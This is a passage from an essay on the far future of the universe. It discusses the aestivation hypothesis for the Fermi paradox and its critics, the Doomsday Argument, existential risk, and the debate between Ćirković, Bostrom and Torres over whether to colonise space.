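5. At least some of them choose to aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

If either of the first two is false, the Fermi paradox has a different answer. Sandberg and colleagues consider the third and fourth hard to judge. The fifth is too weak to support the explanation, because even one civilisation that expanded and stayed awake could be conspicuous. They therefore suggest that sleepers would leave automated guards to stop latecomers from, for example, launching self-replicating probes. A civilisation that can pause itself does not experience the wait, which makes impatience less of a problem.

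The factor of 10^30 is an upper limit, because computing produces heat. A civilisation filling a sphere 160 million light-years in radius and using a single watt would settle at about 3 × 10^-11 K, about 10^19 times the minimum temperature. Sandberg and colleagues work out three cases for a civilisation of this size that converts a supercluster's matter into energy. The last column compares each temperature with today's 2.73 K.

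| Case | Temperature | Power | Total erasures | Gain over computing today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes within 10^33 years, in case protons decay | 8 × 10^-6 K | 6 × 10^21 W | 10^90 | 4 × 10^5 |
| Stops cooling where quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors | 10^-8 K | 10^10 W | 10^93 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Computes close to the temperature floor | 10^-30 K | 10^-75 W | 10^115 | 10^30 |

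The paper gives 10^80 erasures for the first case, but its own figures for power, time and temperature give about 10^90. The same matter would allow nearly 10^85 erasures today, so 10^80 would mean that waiting reduced the total. In the third case, getting rid of the heat from one erasure takes about 10^17 years. Sandberg and colleagues call the second case more realistic. In that case, waiting allows a few hundred million times as many erasures, and the background will be cold enough for this in about 270 billion years. That is still a very good reason to wait, because a civilisation that lost 99% of its energy in the meantime could still perform millions of times more erasures than it could today.

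### Would we notice the sleepers?

If the hypothesis is right, sleepers should limit any natural process that wastes what they will need later. Very massive stars, for example, collapse into black holes and lock up ordinary matter. A civilisation could prevent this by seeding gas clouds with dust, so that they break up into smaller stars. It might also reduce the winds that blow gas out of galaxies, or pull distant matter together before the expansion of space carries it away. Astronomers could test the hypothesis by looking for a shortage of hot, massive stars, or for bound structures heavier than standard cosmology predicts.

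The stars are still shining, so anyone who argues for waiting has to account for the energy they radiate. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, so fusion is "not a major energy waste" for a civilisation that can convert mass into energy. This is the same loss that looked alarming in 2002, expressed as a share of the star's mass.

But a small share is not enough to make sleeping civilisations invisible. By the paper's own test, wasting a resource makes sense only if saving it would use more resources than it would preserve, and wasting starlight seems to fail that test. The Sun's lifetime energy output is equivalent to a mass of about 1.35 × 10^27 kg. A swarm of collectors with the mass of Mercury could capture some 4,000 times its own mass in energy, provided the civilisation had somewhere to store it. Sandberg and colleagues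 accept that observations rule out such swarms on a large scale.

They also argue that sleepers who value ordinary matter would not try to stop galaxies from colliding, although collisions fling gas and stars into intergalactic space. They calculate that steering a galaxy away would use at least 3.5% of its total mass. Since more than 95% of that mass is dark matter, this would consume nearly all the ordinary matter. But for the speeds they quote, 200 to 300 km/s, their rocket equation gives only about 0.1% if the exhaust leaves at the speed of light. That is roughly 2% of the ordinary matter, a loss the sleepers might accept, and the manoeuvre would be hundreds of times brighter than an ordinary galaxy. Both corrections make the quiet sky harder to reconcile with sleepers who are trying to save everything they can, though sleepers who are content with less remain possible.

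### The 2019 objection

The most serious criticism concerns the physics of erasure. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argue that a civilisation can compute today without giving up the later bonus. Bennett helped found the theory of computing without erasure, Hanson is an economist and Riedel is a physicist.

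They begin with what erasure requires. Clearing a bit moves entropy out of a computer's memory, and the entropy has to go somewhere. If it goes into the cosmic background radiation, the price depends on the background's temperature, as Sandberg and colleagues assume. But the universe today is full of objects that have not reached their maximum entropy, and these can absorb it instead. Take two bodies at different temperatures. An engine running between them can drive a machine that clears the memory and pushes its entropy into the colder body. This can go on until the two temperatures are equal, and the number of bits it can clear is

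N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the bodies' combined entropy at the start and S_max is the most they can hold with the same energy. The background temperature does not appear in the formula, so there is no gain from waiting for it to fall.

Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting pays eventually. Once all the matter has reached a single temperature T_R, it can do useful work only against the colder background, at temperature T. For matter with a constant heat capacity C, the number of bits is then

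N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

which grows roughly as 1/T when the background is very cold. But a civilisation reaches this stage only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. Even then it could put off the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using that as a new place for entropy.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The energy in the two bodies remains after they reach the same temperature, and a civilisation can use it later against a colder background. By standard thermodynamics, each bit it erased earlier inside the sealed system reduces the number it can erase later by exactly one. Each bit erased into today's background instead reduces that number by as many as 10^30. So Bennett and colleagues have removed the reason for sleeping now, but not the reason for saving energy.

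Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly, but he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. In the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader objected that no system is perfectly sealed, so some entropy will always leak out at today's high temperature. Bennett and colleagues had already listed the limits of insulation among the questions they left open. The problem is severe at large scales. A civilisation that converted one solar mass into energy and kept the waste heat as radiation at 3 K would need a container about 9,000 light-years in radius. A hotter store could be smaller but would absorb fewer bits. Bennett and colleagues' objection to Sandberg's argument is right in principle and is enough to show that aliens need not be idle, but it is less clear how much they could do today without a penalty.

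### Gather early, spend late

The advice to collect resources early still holds. Ćirković wanted colonisation to begin soon because stars are wasting energy. Sandberg and colleagues want a civilisation to expand before it sleeps, because it can reach more matter if it starts early. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling of the background gives a further reason to take control of matter, even matter already at a uniform temperature, because it can still be used to build containers.

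Using energy later also increases the absolute loss from delay. Ćirković assumed that a century of lost starlight would have been used at 2.73 K. If a civilisation could have stored that energy and used it at 10^-8 K, the loss rises from 2 × 10^37 lifetimes to about 5 × 10^45, which by coincidence is within a factor of ten or so of his original figure. The loss is still the same small share of the total.

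Collecting resources early makes it harder to explain why we see nobody. As another commenter on Overcoming Bias wrote, "Gather your hydrogen now. Use it later. Still visible." Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, raises a similar difficulty about probes. He allows that civilisations may wait for a colder universe, but expects them to send out small automated probes and archives while they wait, as insurance against disaster. A 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs only about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. It could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, so a sleeping civilisation could easily have sent one here.

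## From the far future to existential risk

Both estimates of how much is lost as time passes assume that the civilisation will survive to use the energy it collects, but it may not. An existential risk is one that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its long-term potential. Ćirković has written about such risks, alongside the far future, since the early 2000s.

### Vacuum decay and the Doomsday Argument

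The Resource Letter has a section on vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a small region could drop to a lower one, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could trigger this. They concluded that no foreseeable machine could, because cosmic rays already cause more violent collisions without triggering it. An official review of a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory was also reassuring, though the physicist Adrian Kent criticised its reasoning. Ćirković thought that even an extremely small chance deserved close scrutiny, because no other threat could do as much damage.

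The Letter also covers the Doomsday Argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised in the early 1980s and the philosopher John Leslie first published in 1989. Imagine two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You don't know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn and it is number 7. That draw has a chance of 1 in 10 if the urn is the small one and 1 in 1,000,000 if it is the large one. If you began with even odds, Bayes' theorem puts the probability that you have the small urn at

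(1/10) / (1/10 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

The same reasoning applies to people numbered in order of birth. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 100 billion or, if humanity colonises the Galaxy, 10^18. Your number is about 60 billion. A number that low is ten million times more probable if the total is 100 billion than if it is 10^18. Someone who started 99.9% sure of the larger total should therefore end up about 99.99% sure of the smaller one.

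The larger the possible future population, the more strongly the argument counts against it, which is awkward for anyone who expects an enormous future. The futures Ćirković considers contain far more than 10^18 lives.

In 2002, the physicist Ken Olum proposed a solution to the Doomsday Argument. He held that your existence is evidence that many observers exist, a principle called the self-indication assumption. If a theory predicts N observers, the Doomsday Argument divides its probability by N and the self-indication assumption multiplies it by N, so the two cancel. Bostrom and Ćirković reject this solution in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003). They imagine physicists about to test two theories of a finite universe, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them the test is unnecessary because,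 under the self-indication assumption, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

Olum accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally probable, but suggested that theories describing larger universes might deserve less initial credence. Bostrom and Ćirković then change the example so that both universes are the same size but one is more densely populated. The philosopher bets on the crowded universe and loses when an experiment with only a one-in-a-million chance of error goes against him. Even then, he gives the theory of the less crowded universe odds of only one in a million.

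The example shows a serious drawback of Olum's principle, but it doesn't refute the Doomsday Argument. Bostrom and Ćirković call the argument inconclusive because it depends on which group of observers you count yourself among. They think we may choose a group that blocks the conclusion, partly because the alternatives have strongly counterintuitive results. But they had complained that the best argument for Olum's principle was that it removed counterintuitive results, so their own solution needs more support than its ability to do the same.

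### The risk function

In "Forecast for the Next Eon", Ćirković adds risk to his formula for a civilisation's total number of observer-moments:

Θ = ∫ f_risk(t) N(t)⟨σ(t)⟩ dt

He describes f_risk as the "cumulative probability of existential risks" up to time t, together with their presumed effect on the total. On that definition the formula gives the wrong answer. A cumulative probability of disaster starts at zero and rises towards one, so a perfectly safe civilisation would score nothing while a doomed one kept almost everything. The formula works only if f_risk is the probability that the civilisation has survived until t, which is

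S(t) = exp(−∫ h dt)

where h is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, added up from the start until t. Ćirković also writes that f_risk should be higher at early times because civilisations that have not yet colonised space are more vulnerable. That reasoning describes h. The error is easy to repair, and his general point, that a forecast should discount moments nobody may live to experience, is sound.

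He concludes that his estimate of the loss from delay was conservative because it left out extinction risk. This is true only if delay increases the risk, because risk also makes it less likely that anyone will be around to use the energy saved, which lowers the expected loss from wasted starlight. But a very small increase is enough to make him right. If waiting raises the chance of extinction by more than seven parts in 10^15, the expected loss from the added risk is greater than the loss of a century's starlight.

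In an endnote, he considers the possibility that very few observer-moments typically survive this filtering. Such an obstacle, which Hanson had called the Great Filter, would resolve the Fermi paradox.

### Speed or safety

On 1 June 2002, Walker announced the first two papers of an online symposium in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which he edited: Ćirković's "Cosmological Forecast" and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (Walker 2002, *Practical Cosmology Symposium*). Both estimate how many lives humanity loses by delaying space colonisation. Bostrom's most cautious estimate, which assumes only ten billion biological humans per star, is more than ten trillion potential lives lost for each second of delay.

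Ćirković infers that colonisation should start early. Bostrom argues that the same numbers make safety far more important than speed, because extinction would lose everything while a delay loses only a little. Suppose that resources would last L years and be equally useful in each, and that humanity has a probability p of surviving to use them. After a delay of d years the expected value is proportional to p(L − d). Raising p by one percentage point then makes up for a delay of

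d = 0.01L / (p + 0.01)

If L is a billion years and survival is otherwise almost certain, d is ten million years. If p is 50%, d is nearly 20 million years, because one percentage point is then a larger share of humanity's chance of survival. A calculation based on the expansion of the universe gives a figure of similar size, since a civilisation would lose 1% of the matter within its reach by waiting about 50 million years.

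Ćirković's claim that civilisations confined to one place are in more danger reduces his disagreement with Bostrom. If it is true, colonisation is a safety measure, and Bostrom's reasoning favours starting soon. Suppose that staying on Earth carries a 1% risk of extinction per century and that self-sufficient colonies would halve it. Starting a century earlier would then raise humanity's chance of survival by about half a percentage point, which is worth at least five million years of delay.

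But Ćirković's and Bostrom's positions still differ. Ćirković doesn't estimate how much colonies would reduce the risk, which depends on the threat. A settlement on Mars could survive an asteroid hitting Earth, but not vacuum decay. Bostrom would slow down where haste itself creates danger, as it might with a powerful new technology, and Ćirković's paper doesn't show that this would be wrong.

Bostrom does give one argument for speed. Some utilitarians care only about people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. If new technology might let people alive today live long enough to benefit from colonising space, these utilitarians have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age while they wait for it.

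### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Ćirković refers readers to Bostrom's earlier paper on existential risks for the dangers his own estimate leaves out, and thanks Bostrom for discussions. Bostrom cites the estimate and thanks Ćirković for comments. In 2008 they edited a book together, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, whose subject is wider than existential risk. In *Bibliography*, the risk researcher Seth Baum (2011) defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or even end civilisation at the global scale, which includes disasters from which humanity could recover.

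Fred Adams, who had co-written "A dying universe", contributed a chapter on long-term astrophysical processes. Most of the processes studied in physical eschatology take billions of years or more, so the field is little help in identifying what might kill us this century. It contributes to the study of risk mainly by estimating the stakes. The L in Bostrom's calculation comes from astrophysics, and a larger L makes each percentage point of survival probability more valuable.

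Another link is the study of how observers' own existence biases their evidence. Baum lists "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, which applies this reasoning to the record of past disasters. Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that would have prevented observers from evolving, so the record may make such catastrophes seem rarer than they are.

The order of Ćirković's publications is only weak evidence that studying the far future led him to existential risk, because Bostrom's paper on existential risks came out before the Resource Letter, and "Forecast" cites it. The two interests may have developed together. Ćirković linked them most clearly in 2019, when he used his old estimate of the losses from delay in an argument about whether colonising space is safe.

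### Would colonies make humanity safer?

In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres concluded that spreading through the universe could make humanity's annihilation more likely. In a longer version in the journal *Futures*, Torres opposes Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Torres prefers "maximin", choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

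In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), the philosopher John Danaher sets out Torres's longer argument. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people without a government fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation, and that only a powerful state can stop them. Torres argues that no such state could govern the stars. Messages would take too long, and settlers on different worlds would evolve into different species with different emotions and ways of thinking. They would also have weapons too destructive for deterrence to be reliable. The colonies might not be democracies or close trading partners, which rarely fight each other. Torres therefore regards every second of delay in colonizing space as "immensely desirable".

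Danaher doubts that distance makes war more likely, since colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about, unlike people crowded together on one planet. He also objects to arguing from a chain of events that are each merely possible, without saying how probable an outcome must be before it should affect what we do.

Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's paper serious and well researched but rejects nearly all of it. He first argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, which will no longer act on our distant descendants. Uploaded minds that can easily copy themselves, for example, would have no genes to pass on and little reason to defend territory.

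This is hard to reconcile with another of his arguments. Torres had used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, to suggest that our descendants might have all kinds of values. Ćirković replies that a being devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips, "violent or not", and fill the universe with its own values. Such selection favours whoever expands and wins conflicts. His conjecture that civilisations tend to maximise their observer-moments raises the same problem, because it would give even peaceful minds a reason to want their neighbours' matter.

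He is more convincing on the practical difficulties of war. An attacker would have to send forces across light-years against defenders who were already in place and could destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Even if civilisations had claimed 99% of the Galaxy's stars, billions would remain unclaimed. These points count strongly against wars of plunder, but less against wars of fear, in which the aim is to destroy a rival before it strikes. Ćirković thinks a weapon that could destroy a galaxy is fantasy, since pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy in more than 3,000 Suns' worth of matter. But an attacker would only need to kill the inhabitants. A million-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10^23 joules, roughly the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

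Ćirković also argues that Torres's reasoning would justify repression on Earth. If diversity leads to war, and our descendants will diversify on Earth too, then somebody would have to suppress diversity there as well. He calls this conclusion repugnant. But he leaves out part of Torres's argument, which is about diversity combined with distances that make common government impossible. On Earth such a government is at least possible. Ćirković makes a better objection when he says that the argument applies poorly to the Solar System, where messages take minutes or hours. Torres's case is therefore weaker against settling Mars than against settling other galaxies.

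His last objection is that giving up colonisation would leave the Galaxy to other species. If Torres is right about interstellar war, the Earth would then be an easy target. The objection works if there are aliens nearby, which Ćirković thinks reasonably likely. Yet he also says that delay probably loses around 10^46 lives, rather than the 10^38 that Torres took from Bostrom, and he calculated his own figure by assuming that humanity was the first technological civilisation in the Local Supercluster. Torres's number was better anyway, because it is close to the corrected figure of 2 × 10^37.

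### How dangerous is staying at home?

To compare risks, Ćirković uses the "asteroid test", which accepts a human-made risk if it is smaller than the largest natural risk we can't avoid. He puts the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction at about 10^-8 per year, and concludes that we can "sleep soundly" about vacuum decay. This standard is more relaxed than the one in the Resource Letter, where the scale of the damage justified attention to a tiny probability. The earlier standard suits vacuum decay better, because the decay would destroy any colonies it reached as well as the Earth.

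He also concludes that without extensive space technology humanity can last for only "a minuscule fraction" of the Earth's remaining habitable time, but his estimate of the impact rate doesn't show this. At 10^-8 per year, the average wait for such an impact is 100 million years, about a tenth of the billion or so years that the Earth should stay habitable. If we include supervolcanoes, which he thinks are about twice as likely, the average wait for either disaster is about 33 million years.

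Waiting a century to colonise space therefore adds only one to three chances in a million of existential catastrophe from natural disasters. On Bostrom's reckoning, that still outweighs the lost time itself, since a century is one ten-millionth of a billion years. But if colonising space a century earlier changed the human-made risk by even one in 10,000, in either direction, that would matter far more than asteroids and volcanoes. The dispute between Ćirković and Torres depends on the direction and size of this change, which neither estimates.

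Ćirković says his reply is not a defence of maxipok, and that space colonisation doesn't need a justification based on consequences. "Forecast" had based the case for starting early on maximising a total. By 2019 he was also appealing to duties, virtues and rights, though he still held that colonisation was the best guarantee of long-term survival.

### Whom would a colony save?

His later writing on settlement is more polemical. Ćirković (2022), in *The nutshell kings*, compares opponents of settlement to someone telling early humans never to leave Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, defends speaking about humanity's future in space as something "we" will do. The anthropologist John Traphagan had asked which humanity space colonisation would save. Ćirković considers this question as trivial as asking which humanity an existential cataclysm would destroy, since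 the answer to that is all of it.

The two questions are less alike than Ćirković thinks, because a colony would save only its own residents from a catastrophe that ended life on Earth. The philosopher James Johnson-Schwartz and colleagues made this point in 2021, writing that a settlement's direct beneficiaries would seem to be the settlers and their descendants. Ćirković answers that nobody would say the same of eradicating smallpox, which people supported even in countries that had already got rid of it. But eradication protected people everywhere from infection, while a colony on Mars would not protect anyone on Earth from an asteroid. He has a better answer for disasters that destroy civilisation without killing everyone, since an advanced colony could then help the survivors rebuild.

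Bostrom described much of this disagreement in 2003. A colony that keeps the species going is immensely valuable if what matters is the total number of good lives, whoever gets a place in it, but those left on Earth have much less reason to pay for one if what matters is the people who already exist. Ćirković's observer-moments fit the first view, because their total is the same whoever has them.
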